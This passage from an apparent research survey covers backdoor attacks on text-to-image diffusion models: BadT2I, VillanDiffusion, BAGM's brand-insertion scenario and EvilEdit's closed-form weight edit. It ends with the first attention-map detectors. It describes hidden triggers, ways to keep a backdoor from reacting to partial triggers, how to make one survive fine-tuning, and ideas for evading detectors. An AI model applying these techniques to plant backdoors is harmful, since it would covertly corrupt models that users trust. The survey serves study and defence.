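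The object backdoor replaces one object with another, such as a dog with a cat. Zhai and colleagues make the training pairs by editing captions, which avoids having to edit pictures. They take a picture of a cat with a caption such as "A cat on a sofa", change the caption to "A dog on a sofa", and put the trigger in front. D is trained to give the same estimate for the noisy cat picture with the changed caption as D₀ gives with the original caption. The regularization loss uses pictures of dogs with their own captions. The attack needs only 250 pictures of each animal, and learning from D₀ instead of directly from the pictures is meant to prevent overfitting to so few.

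Anyone inspecting these pairs would find cats labelled as dogs. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* criticises earlier attacks for relying on such mismatches, which are easy to detect. The criticism matters less for BadT2I because its attacker never has to show anyone the training data.

For the style backdoor, D receives a caption with the trigger and D₀ receives the same caption followed by "black and white photo". Training makes D's noise estimate match D₀'s, so the attacker doesn't need any black and white photos. This resembles the teacher–student training that Struppek and colleagues used for target attributes, but it matches noise estimates instead of embeddings.

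The object backdoor also worked on words related in meaning to those in the training captions. With the trigger in front, "puppy" produced a kitten, although the captions had mentioned only "dog" and "dogs". Zhai and colleagues also mapped where in the image the trigger token received most attention. For the pixel backdoor this was the patch, for the object backdoor the nose, whiskers and ears that distinguish a cat from a dog, and for the style backdoor the whole picture.

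### How often the target appeared

Zhai and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each target, they inserted an invisible trigger into 1,000 MS-COCO captions. They also trained a classifier for each kind of target to recognise tampered images.

| Target | Attack success rate | FID without trigger (clean model: 12.97) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
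| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

The patches appeared far more reliably than the objects and styles, and needed only 2,000 training steps, compared with 8,000 for the others. The classifiers were over 90% accurate for objects and over 95% for patches and styles, so their errors can't explain most of the gap. Patches are probably easier to learn because they are the same pixels in the same place every time, whereas a cat has to fit into a different scene for each prompt.

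Zhai and colleagues also put one backdoor of each kind into a single model, using the rare strings "alz", "zshq" and "sks" as triggers. The success rates were 98.1% for the patch, 61.8% for the object and 72.9% for the style, close to the rates for models with only one backdoor each.

In later tests by other teams, BadT2I's success rate varies with the target. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% success with both a single token and a sentence as the trigger. It describes the target as filling only part of the image, so the target may well have been a patch. A results table hosted by AlphaNeural, in which GPT-4o judged the images, gives 99.6% for the pixel backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 40.3% for the object backdoor. The EvilEdit study got 47.5% in its own test. The high figures are therefore weak evidence of how well BadT2I swaps objects. The pixel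 backdoor is also less reliable on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the AlphaNeural table gives it 67.7%.

### Invisible characters and ordinary sentences

The standard trigger in BadT2I is the zero-width space (U+200B), a character that takes up no room on the screen and has no meaning that could disturb the rest of the prompt.

The zero-width-space trigger works only if the character reaches the text encoder. The attack's code repository (zhaisf, in *BadT2I*) includes instructions to install a text-cleaning package called ftfy or choose a visible trigger such as "sks". Without the package, the tokenizer probably falls back on a simpler cleaning routine that deletes invisible characters. If so, the same model's backdoor could work on one computer and fail on another. A service could also block this trigger by deleting zero-width spaces, which English prompts don't need.

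Zhai and colleagues also tested a trigger made of ordinary words, "I love diffusion", which CLIP's tokenizer splits into "i", "love", "dif" and "fusion". At first the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of the trigger's words, which would soon have exposed the backdoor. They solved this by changing the captions in the regularization loss. Half the time they put some of the trigger's words, but never all of them, at the front of the caption, and the other half they inserted the full phrase elsewhere. This trained the denoiser to ignore partial and misplaced triggers, and in the sample images only the full phrase at the start of the prompt produced the patch. They give no success rate for this version.

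Without such training, backdoors may often respond to partial triggers. *TokenScanner* (2026) examined backdoors in LoRAs, small add-on files that modify a model, and found that most fragments of a trigger could activate them, as could most tokens with similar embeddings. A defender therefore doesn't need to guess the exact phrase.

Later studies use a different sentence, "I like this photo." *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) lists it alongside the zero-width space as a BadT2I trigger. The sentence looks harmless, but people rarely begin an image prompt with it, so in practice the attacker would still have to get it into the prompt.

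Zhai and colleagues also tested ONION, an existing defence that uses a language model to find and delete words that don't fit their sentence. They tested it against the landscape patch with the zero-width space as the trigger. At ONION's mildest setting, the attack's success rate fell from 97.8% to 82.2%. At the strictest it fell to 17.8%, but FID rose from 13.00 to 18.86 because ONION also deleted words necessary for generating the right pictures. Image prompts are often short lists of objects and styles, so a filter designed for fluent sentences is poorly suited to them.

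### Ten thousand steps of further training

Many people who download a generator train it further on their own pictures. This usually changes the denoiser, so it is more likely to disrupt a backdoor there than one in the text encoder.

To test this, Zhai and colleagues trained the landscape patch into a model for 4,000 steps, then trained the model for up to 10,000 more steps on ordinary captioned images. They measured the mean squared error between the corner of the generated image and the patch, where a low value means the backdoor still works. After the 10,000 additional steps, the error was 0.068, which they consider low. Ordinary training apparently does little to remove the backdoor because its captions never contain the trigger, so nothing trains the denoiser to stop reacting to it.

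The result changed when the ordinary captions did contain the trigger. The backdoor weakened gradually when the trigger appeared at random positions, but when it appeared at the start of the caption, where the attacker had put it, the error soon rose to the level of a clean model. A defender who knows the trigger and its position can therefore remove the backdoor easily, but finding them is hard. The experiment covers only the pixel backdoor, the most reliable of the three, and the object and style backdoors might fade sooner.

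### When the clean encoder barely notices the trigger

In *VillanDiffusion*, a month after BadT2I, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) also put a backdoor into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without changing its text encoder. They trained a LoRA for 50,000 steps with one picture per step. The target was a fixed picture of either a cat or a hacker, which replaced everything the prompt described. They tried ten triggers on two sets of captioned images, one of Pokémon and one of celebrities' faces, and counted a generated image as a success if its pixels were close enough to the target's.

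The trigger "mignneko" produced the target at least 99.6% of the time in all four combinations of collection and target. "Anonymous" was much less dependable:

| Images and target | Target appears with "anonymous" | Target appears without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, cat | 23% | 18% |
| Pokémon, hacker | 88% | 78% |
| Faces, cat | 4% | 6% |
| Faces, hacker | 81% | 2% |

With the Pokémon dataset and the hacker image as the target, the model drew the target most of the time, with or without the trigger. Its FID was 184, compared with 50 for the clean model, so it would not have passed for a working generator.

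Chou and colleagues attribute such failures to the similarity between a caption's embeddings with and without the trigger. If the two are nearly the same, the denoiser learns to draw the target for both or for neither. Training can't increase the difference because the encoder is frozen, but an attacker who poisons the encoder can train it to move the triggered embedding as far as necessary.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The faces have the same captions whichever target the attacker chooses, so the similarity doesn't change, yet "anonymous" worked 81% of the time with the hacker and 4% with the cat. The target picture must also matter. An attacker who leaves the encoder clean therefore has to test triggers for each target, because one that works for one target may fail for another.

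### The same logos at three depths

In *BAGM*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) planted the same three associations at three places in the pipeline. This allows a fairer comparison of encoder and denoiser attacks than most, which also compare different targets. In the paper's scenario, a fast-food company pays the provider of an image generator to insert its brand into the pictures. A prompt containing "burger" should still produce a burger, but one from McDonald's. "Coffee" is tied to Starbucks and "drink" to Coca-Cola.

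The surface attack adds a few lines of code after the tokenizer. When the tokens include "coffee", the code adds the brand's tokens before or after it, or replaces it with them. The attack leaves the weights unchanged, and Vice and colleagues concede that anyone who knows enough and looks at the code would find it. The shallow attack trains the text encoder, and the deep attack trains the denoiser, each on 250 branded photographs per product. The deep attack uses only the trigger words as captions.

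They attacked Stable Diffusion and two generators with a different design, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, and measured success in two ways. First, a clean CLIP model classified each image as the brand, the ordinary product or anything else. Second, a captioning model called BLIP described each image, and the attack succeeded if the description named the brand. To measure side effects, they used CLIP to compare how well images matched prompts without a trigger before and after the attack.

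| Generator | Attack | Brand according to CLIP | Brand named by BLIP | Change on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Tokenizer | 47% | 12% | 0 |
| | Text encoder | 88% | 39% | 0.020 |
| | Denoiser | 76% | 25% | 0.007 |
| Kandinsky | Tokenizer | 70% | 20% | 0 |
| | Text encoder | 69% | 25% | 0.007 |
| | Denoiser | 60% | 29% | 0.007 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | Tokenizer | 88% | 34% | 0 |
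| | Text encoder | 71% | 17% | 0.041 |
| | Denoiser | 67% | 8% | 0.008 |

The two measures disagree widely. CLIP has only three options and may choose the brand for a picture that merely resembles its advertising, while BLIP may omit a visible logo. Judging by the ratios in the study, CLIP labeled roughly 14% to 22% of images from the unaltered models as showing the brand. The abstract's claim that the backdoors raise the bias more than fivefold holds only for the encoder and denoiser attacks on Stable Diffusion.

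Robustness, a further measure, is the share of images in which CLIP recognises either the brand or the ordinary product. It was at least 87% in every case, so the images usually stayed on topic.

Measured with CLIP, training the encoder worked better than training the denoiser in all three generators, though it disturbed other prompts more in two of them. This advantage is less certain than it looks because Vice and colleagues trained the two for different lengths of time. On Stable Diffusion, for example, they trained the encoder for 200 epochs and the denoiser for 10,000. On DeepFloyd-IF, the few lines of code worked best. That generator can evidently already depict the brands well enough when the prompt names them, so training it doesn't make the attack more effective.

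To see whether the everyday words made a difference, they also trained an encoder on Stable Diffusion with the rare strings "C47", "7R33" and "81K3" as triggers. The success rate was 87%, almost the same as with "burger", "coffee" and "drink". With everyday words as triggers, however, the model partly loses the ability to draw things like an unbranded coffee. The test of side effects doesn't detect this loss because it uses only prompts without the trigger words. Jang (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, later dropped the trigger and trained models to add logos to images in general.

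### Encoder or denoiser?

For a target that words can describe, poisoning the text encoder takes less computing time than training the denoiser. Struppek and colleagues needed only captions and less than two minutes on one graphics processor. BadT2I needs captioned images, which Zhai and colleagues took from a public collection, so computing time is the greater obstacle. Its quickest version trains the denoiser, which has about seven times as many parameters as the encoder, for up to two hours on four newer processors. A LoRA reduces the number of parameters to train, though Chou and colleagues still trained theirs for 50,000 steps.

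The extra effort lets an attacker choose targets that a poisoned encoder can't produce. No caption describes the exact pixels of a particular landscape in a particular corner, and probably no embedding would make a clean denoiser draw them while keeping the rest of the scene. The same applies to the fixed pictures in *VillanDiffusion*. An attacker has to train the denoiser to get a specific logo, watermark or propaganda image that the model has never seen, but poisoning the encoder is enough to get a cat or a watercolour.

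A backdoor in either the text encoder or the denoiser can swap one object for another. The swap may be harder to detect when the backdoor is in the denoiser, because Zhai (2025) found in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* that BadT2I's trigger disturbs the activity of the network's neurons less than the triggers of the poisoned encoder and *VillanDiffusion* do. But part of that difference may come from the attacks' targets. In the test cases listed in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, the poisoned encoders replace the whole prompt with a scene such as "Ducks in a river", while BadT2I only turns a tiger into a zebra or a dog into a cat. A smaller change to the picture would probably leave a smaller trace wherever the backdoor was.

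## 2023–2024: concept editing becomes a backdoor that needs no training

Nearly every attack up to the end of 2023 involved training some part of the model, which took from about a minute to many hours. EvilEdit, which Wang and colleagues presented in October 2024, calculates the altered weights directly in about a second. Its formula comes from two tools that researchers built in 2023 to correct an image generator's assumptions and to remove concepts from it.

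### Making roses blue by default

Stable Diffusion draws red roses when given the prompt "a pack of roses", although the prompt doesn't mention a colour. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, a tool that changes such defaults. The user supplies a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". TIME pairs each token of the source prompt with the same token in the destination prompt and discards the extra word "blue". The embedding of "roses" in the destination prompt still reflects "blue", because CLIP's encoder lets each token draw on the ones before it.

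TIME then changes the key and value matrices so that the source tokens receive the keys and values of their partners. Let W be one of these matrices, W* its replacement, c_i the embedding of a source token and d_i the embedding of its partner. TIME chooses the W* that minimises

Σ ‖W\*c_i − Wd_i‖² + λ‖W\* − W‖²

The first term measures how far the source tokens still are from their partners. The second adds up the squares of all changes to the matrix, and λ sets how heavily they count. Both terms are quadratic in W*, so there is a single minimum, and setting the derivative to zero gives it:

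W\* = (Σ Wd_i c_iᵀ + λW)(Σ c_i c_iᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here, I is the identity matrix. The calculation uses no images and no training steps. It took about 0.4 seconds for all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits, one at a time. After turning "a dog" into "a green dog", for example, they checked related prompts that should also change, such as "a puppy", and neighbouring prompts that should not, such as "a cat". They used CLIP to measure which description each image fitted better.

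| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt shows the new attribute | 10.5% | 88.1% |
| Related prompts show it | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Neighbouring prompts keep their usual look | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| FID | 12.67 | 12.10 |

The edits also changed about a fifth of the images for neighbouring prompts, yet FID improved slightly. Orgad and colleagues had the same problem when they used TIME to reduce gender stereotypes. Editing "CEO" raised the share of women in the pictures from 4% to 35%, but an edit meant to show more women as software developers also changed the pictures of CEOs.

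### A list of things to leave alone

TIME's λ term holds back all changes to a matrix equally, whether or not they affect anything people ask for. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the user name the concepts that should stay as they are. Their method, UCE, minimises

Σ over edited concepts ‖W\*c_i − v_i‖² + Σ over preserved concepts ‖W\*c_j − Wc_j‖²

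where v_i is the key or value that an edited concept should receive. The solution has the same form as before. TIME is the special case in which the preserved "concepts" are just the 768 coordinate axes of the embedding space, weighted by λ.

The choice of v_i determines what the edit does. To erase an artist's style, UCE gives the artist's name the keys and values of the word "art". To tone down unwanted content, it gives the words for that content the keys and values of an empty prompt. To balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of a profession, it adds measured amounts of "male" and "female" to the profession's own keys and values, and repeats this until the proportions are about right.

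Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, each in a separate copy of the model. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6% of the images generated from prompts for it, down from 78.2%. Its accuracy on the other nine objects rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%, even though the preserve list was empty. Erasure was less complete for some objects, with the classifier still recognising a garbage truck in 14.8% of the images and a church in 8.4%.

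Researchers still use and extend this approach. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline and describes it as suitable for any generator with linear projections in its cross-attention. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the same objective but produces sparse matrices, in which many entries are zero.

### A trigger in place of an artist

A backdoor gives a trigger the keys and values of a target, much as UCE gives an artist's name those of "art". The calculation is the same, but someone erasing a style wants it gone however a prompt refers to it, while an attacker wants to change the output only for prompts that contain the trigger. For example, "beautiful cat" should produce a zebra while "cat" still produces a cat.

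*BadEdit* had already used model editing to backdoor language models with only 15 samples. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024), which appeared in the same month as *EvilEdit*, used model editing to backdoor several vision models, including Stable Diffusion.

Wang and colleagues use TIME's loss for one pair of embeddings, c_tr for the trigger and c_ta for the target. They minimise

‖W\*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W\* − W‖²

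and the solution is

W\* = (Wc_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

A little algebra shows how simple the resulting change is. Subtracting W from both sides gives

W\* − W = [Wc_ta c_trᵀ + λW − W(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)](c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The two λW terms cancel, which leaves

W\* − W = W(c_ta − c_tr) c_trᵀ (c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Multiplying c_trᵀ by the matrix in the last bracket only stretches it by the factor ‖c_tr‖² + λ, so multiplying by the inverse divides it by that factor:

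W\* − W = W(c_ta − c_tr) c_trᵀ / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)

This is a column vector times a row vector, or a rank-one matrix. For any embedding x, the edited matrix therefore gives

W\*x = Wx + s(x) · (Wc_ta − Wc_tr),  where s(x) = (c_tr · x) / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)

Every embedding shifts in the same direction, from the trigger's old output towards the target's. The size of the shift, s(x), is proportional to the overlap between x and the trigger, so an embedding at right angles to the trigger doesn't shift.

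Suppose embeddings have two entries instead of 768, with W = diag(2, 3), c_tr = (1, 0), c_ta = (0, 1) and λ = 1. The clean matrix turns the trigger into (2, 0) and the target into (0, 3), so the direction of the shift is (−2, 3). Dividing by ‖c_tr‖² + λ = 2 and multiplying by the row vector (1, 0) gives the change, and

W\* = [[1, 0], [1.5, 3]]

The trigger's output is now (1, 1.5), halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 3). The target keeps its output of (0, 3) because it has no overlap with the trigger, so the model can still draw zebras on request. An ordinary word with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with the trigger, so its output moves from (1.2, 2.4) to (0.6, 3.3). TIME's users saw the same kind of spillover in cats and CEOs.

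### What λ controls

In this example the trigger gets only halfway to the target, because λ counts as much as the trigger's squared length. In general, it covers this share of the distance:

‖c_tr‖² / (‖c_tr‖² + λ)

If both embeddings are ten times longer, with c_tr = (10, 0) and c_ta = (0, 10), and λ is still 1, the share rises from 1/2 to 100/101. The edited matrix is then roughly [[0.02, 0], [2.97, 3]]. It maps the trigger to (0.2, 29.7), close to the target's output of (0, 30). The same λ therefore limits the edit less when the embeddings are longer.

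CLIP's embeddings are probably long in this sense. If the 768 entries of an embedding are typically about 1 in size, its squared length is about 768, and the default λ of 1 in *EvilEdit* moves the trigger 99.9% of the way. The tests of TIME are consistent with this estimate. As λ varied from 0.01 to 100, the share of related prompts that showed the new attribute stayed between 62.5% and 67.8%. It fell to 33.1% only when λ reached 100,000.

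Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000. The success rate stayed fairly stable, but lower values changed the images from ordinary prompts more, and at 0.001 the model was useless. The one-pair formula doesn't explain this collapse, because s(x) approaches a finite value as λ goes to zero. But the default trigger uses several overlapping embeddings, which can bring the matrix that must be inverted close to having no inverse. Orgad and colleagues also found their own calculation numerically unstable for λ below 0.01. Either effect could be responsible, and *EvilEdit* gives no explanation.

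### Keeping "beautiful" and "cat" intact

The embedding of "beautiful cat" overlaps with those of "beautiful" and "cat", so the basic formula shifts all three. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues put every word of the trigger on a protected whitelist, their version of UCE's preserve list. The loss then includes a penalty ‖W\*p − Wp‖² for each protected embedding p. The same algebra as before gives

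W\* − W = W(c_ta − c_tr) c_trᵀ (c_tr c_trᵀ + Σ ppᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The direction of the shift stays the same, and the whitelist changes only which embeddings shift and by how much. In two dimensions, let "beautiful cat" be (10, 10) and "cat" (10, 0), with λ = 1. The table shows how large a part of the full shift each embedding undergoes:

| Embedding | No whitelist | "cat" on the whitelist |
|---|---|---|
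| "beautiful cat", (10, 10) | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| "cat", (10, 0) | 49.8% | 1.0% |
| Another word, (0, 10) | 49.8% | 98.0% |

The whitelist protects "cat" and barely weakens the backdoor, but the other word now shifts nearly as far as the trigger. Such collisions are much easier to avoid with 768 dimensions. Even so, the formula protects only the listed words, and anything else that resembles the trigger may shift more than it would without the list.

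A phrase such as "beautiful cat" can work as a trigger because the embedding of "cat" after "beautiful" differs from that of "cat" alone. CLIP's text encoder computes each token's embedding from only that token and the ones before it, so "beautiful" has the same embedding in "beautiful cat" as in "beautiful flower". The edit therefore has to work through the embedding of "cat" or those at later positions. UCE similarly aligns only the last token of a phrase. *EvilEdit* writes the trigger as a single vector and doesn't specify which positions it comes from.

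In the sample images, prompts for a cat or a beautiful flower could set off the backdoor without the whitelist, but produced the correct images with it. Wang and colleagues give no rates for these cases, and they didn't test phrases close to the trigger, such as "lovely cat" or "beautiful kitten". The formula suggests that these would often produce the target too, since their embeddings probably overlap strongly with the trigger's and they aren't on the whitelist.

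### How many edits fit into one model

With several triggers, an ordinary embedding shifts slightly towards every target whose trigger it overlaps with. Wang and colleagues put up to five backdoors into one model, using triggers made of a rare string and a noun, such as "mb pen", which produced a llama, and "cf cat", which produced a banana. With all five, the success rate was still 99.5%, but each addition moved images from ordinary prompts further from those of the clean model. They warn that adding more backdoors would eventually make the model unusable, though they stopped at five.

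The benign tools give a better idea of where the limit lies. Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some of them and put all the others on the preserve list. They measured the effect on 30,000 MS-COCO captions, which have nothing to do with the artists:

| Artists erased | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.49 | – | 31.32 |
| 10 | 15.56 | 0.13 | 31.48 |
| 50 | 15.10 | 0.22 | 31.22 |
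| 100 | 15.09 | 0.30 | 30.08 |
| 500 | 72.40 | 0.44 | 21.06 |
| 1,000 | 85.48 | 0.47 | 16.79 |

Image quality fell sharply somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures. LPIPS rose steadily from the start, but FID hardly changed until after 100 erasures. Weaker protection may explain part of the decline, because each additional artist erased was also removed from the preserve list, which was empty in the last row.

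TIME has no preserve list and did worse. When Orgad and colleagues made 82 edits at once, 89% of the edited prompts showed the new attribute, but only 47% of neighbouring images kept their usual look. Later methods that combine a formula with some training can handle more edits. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), MACE can remove up to 100 concepts and EMCID can make more than 1,000 changes at once. An attacker who wants only a handful of triggers needs far fewer edits than these.

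### 19.2 million parameters, one direction

The figure of 19.2 million edited parameters follows from the sizes of the layers. Stable Diffusion 1.x has 16 cross-attention layers, each with one key matrix and one value matrix. Every matrix has 768 columns, one for each entry of an embedding, and as many rows as its layer has channels. Five layers have 320 channels, five have 640 and six have 1,280, which gives

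2 × 768 × (5 × 320 + 5 × 640 + 6 × 1,280) = 19,169,280

The whole denoiser has about 860 million parameters, so this is 2.2% of it. TIME edits the same matrices.

The edit contains much less information than this number suggests. For one trigger vector, the change to each of the 32 matrices is a column of 320, 640 or 1,280 numbers multiplied by a row of 768. The row depends only on the embeddings and λ, so all 32 matrices share it. The columns and the shared row total 25,728 numbers.

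This regularity could reveal the attack. Anyone who has the original model can subtract its weights from the suspicious copy's, and if EvilEdit was the only change, all 32 differences should show the same pattern. Without a whitelist, the shared row points in the direction of the trigger's embedding. Using several token vectors or adding several backdoors would make the pattern more complicated, but it would still be much simpler than the one training usually leaves. Wang and colleagues didn't test this inspection.

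### The comparison with three trained attacks

Wang and colleagues compared EvilEdit with the poisoned text encoder of Struppek and colleagues, with BadT2I, and with an attack based on personalization, which teaches a generator one particular object from a few pictures. All four attacks were meant to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce a zebra. The clean model had an FID of 16.16.

| Attack | Success rate | FID | LPIPS | Seconds | Samples | Parameters changed |
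|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder | 98.4% | 17.11 | 0.20 | 64 | 635,561 | 123 million |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 16.52 | 0.22 | 43,962 | 500 | 860 million |
| Personalization | 69.8% | 21.06 | 0.51 | 144 | 6 | 860 million |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 16.29 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 19.2 million |

EvilEdit has the best figure in every column, but some of the gaps matter less than they appear to. The 635,561 samples listed for the poisoned encoder are the full caption collection, from which Struppek and colleagues drew only 16,000 in their standard setting, and captions are easy to get. The two methods also succeed almost equally often. EvilEdit's main advantages over a poisoned encoder are that it needs no data, takes about a minute less, and leaves the encoder unmodified.

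*EvilEdit* claims to insert a backdoor in one second on a "consumer-grade GPU", but it reports running all its experiments on an A800, a data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory. The claim is still believable, because TIME edited the same matrices in less than half a second on a gaming card.

To use a picture as the target, Wang and colleagues first apply textual inversion, which adjusts an embedding until the model draws that picture and leaves the model itself unchanged. They then put this embedding into the formula as c_ta. With a photo of a zebra, this version also succeeded 100% of the time, but finding the embedding took another 301 seconds.

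### One short prompt

The 100% result comes from 1,000 images generated with one prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat". This is an easy test because few words precede the trigger. In a longer prompt, the embedding of "cat" also reflects the words before it, so it overlaps less with the c_tr in the formula and shifts less. Other tokens may also describe actions that suit a cat but not a zebra.

Wang and colleagues claim that the backdoor works wherever the trigger appears in the prompt. For longer prompts, they show sample images, with a cat on a rooftop or on a bench, but give no success rate. They also placed a one-word trigger, "cat", in 80 prompt templates and plotted its values in the first cross-attention layer. After the edit, these values fell among the target's. This is some evidence that the shift survives changes in wording, although the templates are all short.

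Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *REDEditing* with more varied prompts. They used "cat" as the trigger and a zebra as the target, and generated ten images for each of 100 prompts. EvilEdit's success rate fell to 82.0%, compared with 80.4% for the poisoned encoder, 61.1% for personalization and 42.6% for BadT2I. The order stayed the same, and EvilEdit again led the encoder by less than two percentage points. Another team has since measured a success rate of 12.75% for EvilEdit.

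The side effects looked much worse in this test. EvilEdit raised the FID on prompts without the trigger from 19.47 to 45.48, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a rise of only 0.13. The poisoned encoder did less damage, with an FID of 30.11, which reverses the earlier result. Several differences between the tests could have contributed to the disagreement. Guo and colleagues seem to have used Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a one-word trigger gets no whitelist. They were also presenting a rival attack, which scored 91.3% with an FID of 25.34, and had little reason to tune EvilEdit carefully. Even so, the disagreement is large enough to leave the claim of negligible side effects in doubt.

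Their timings are inconclusive too. Those for the three trained attacks match the ones in *EvilEdit*, converted to minutes, so they are probably copied. The timing for EvilEdit is 0.08 minutes, or about five seconds, which is slower than the paper's own figure, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

### Keys, values or both?

EvilEdit changes both the key and value matrices. Changing the keys alters how attention is distributed over the words, which the first detectors check for traces of backdoors. Could an attacker avoid detection by editing only the values?

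The tests of TIME suggest that editing only the value matrices would work, but less well. The new attribute appeared in 59.8% of the images from related prompts, compared with 67.8% when both the key and value matrices were edited. But editing only the values caused less spillover. These figures come from just eight edits.

Guo and colleagues ran a similar test with their own attack. It succeeded 91.3% of the time when they edited both the key and value matrices, 85.9% when they edited only the value matrices, and 78.4% when they edited only the key matrices. The keys-only result is hard to reconcile with how cross-attention works. Keys only set the weights with which the layer averages the values, and if the value matrices are clean, none of the values in a prompt about a cat should describe a zebra. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this. Success fell to 24.6% when they edited only the first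 cross-attention layer and 32.2% when they edited only the last. These drops are easier to understand, because all the other layers still guided the image toward a cat.

### After further training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor survives further training. They trained either the whole denoiser or a LoRA on captioned Pokémon pictures. *EvilEdit* reports the outcome inconsistently. Its introduction gives a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps of training all parameters, while the section on the experiment gives up to 80% after 1,500 steps. The graph in that section runs to 15,000 steps, so one of the step counts may be missing a zero. Both success rates are also maximums, although the lowest value matters more for judging whether the backdoor survives.

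By either figure, most triggered prompts still produced a zebra. The algebra of the edit partly explains this. When a caption contains an embedding x, a step of ordinary gradient descent changes a key or value matrix by some column vector times xᵀ. The trigger's output then shifts in proportion to x · c_tr, the same overlap as before. Captions about Pokémon probably overlap little with "beautiful cat", so they hardly weaken the backdoor. Training on pictures of cats would be a harder test, which *EvilEdit* doesn't report.

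## 2024: the first detectors, built on attention maps and prompt changes

Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually doesn't know the trigger, the target or which weights the attacker changed. Between April and August 2024, shortly before EvilEdit appeared, three teams proposed defences that work without this information by handling one prompt at a time. T2IShield compares the parts of the picture that different words influence. UFID adds words to the prompt and checks whether the picture changes as much as it should. Textual perturbation rewrites every prompt before it reaches the text encoder, to try to destroy the trigger.

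### Attention maps that look alike

A token's cross-attention weights, laid out over the picture, form its attention map. For a harmless prompt such as "blonde man with glasses near beach", each word's map follows its meaning, so the map for "glasses" should be strongest around the eyes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own. They call this the assimilation phenomenon. (They are not the group behind EvilEdit.)

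They reason that the trigger has to suppress the other words to produce the target. The attention formula suggests another cause. The maps depend on both the words and the queries, which come from the picture as it forms. If the picture turns into a cat, it contains no glasses or beach for those words to match, so their maps lose their distinct shapes. Assimilation should then be strong when the target replaces the whole picture and weak when it replaces a single object.

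T2IShield measures assimilation with two statistics, both of which start from each token's average map over 50 denoising steps. Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT) calculates how far the maps are from their common average:

F = (1/L) Σ ‖M_i − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, M_i is the map of token i, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all locations. Suppose a picture has two locations and a prompt has two tokens, with maps (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and F is 0.71. If a trigger pulls the maps to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), F drops to 0.14. Real maps have many more locations, and T2IShield flags a prompt when F is below 2.5.

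The other statistic, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), also measures how the maps differ. It compresses each map to 20 numbers and computes their covariance matrix, which records how they vary together from token to token. It takes the matrix's logarithm so that an ordinary linear classifier can handle it. The classifier is trained to separate harmless prompts from triggered ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both statistics on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the poisoned encoder of Struppek and colleagues and with VillanDiffusion. They set the threshold and trained the classifier on 3,000 triggered prompts and 3,000 harmless ones from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts by real users. They then tested on another 3,000 of each, with new triggers and targets. The table is based on the published results. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained a trigger, and recall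 is the share of triggered prompts that T2IShield flagged. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of harmless and triggered prompts for each attack.

| Attack | Statistic | Precision | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder | FTT | 92.5% | 97.8% | about 8% |
| Poisoned encoder | CDA | 96.6% | 85.8% | about 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | FTT | 66.1% | 95.8% | about 49% |
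| VillanDiffusion | CDA | 80.2% | 95.0% | about 23% |

VillanDiffusion is harder to detect because its trigger makes the attention maps similar in shape but leaves differences in strength. It also seems to cause many more false alarms at the same FTT threshold, possibly because harmless prompts also pass through the altered model. VillanDiffusion's LoRA, which the team trained on pictures of faces, may change the attention maps for those prompts too.

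Even the low false-alarm rates would be a problem in practice, because triggered prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger for a poisoned encoder, CDA would raise about 35 false alarms for every correct one.

CDA also needs examples of backdoors to learn from. After training on VillanDiffusion alone, it caught only 67.6% of the prompts that triggered the poisoned encoder. FTT, which has one threshold to set, still caught 98.3% of them when that threshold was set using VillanDiffusion.

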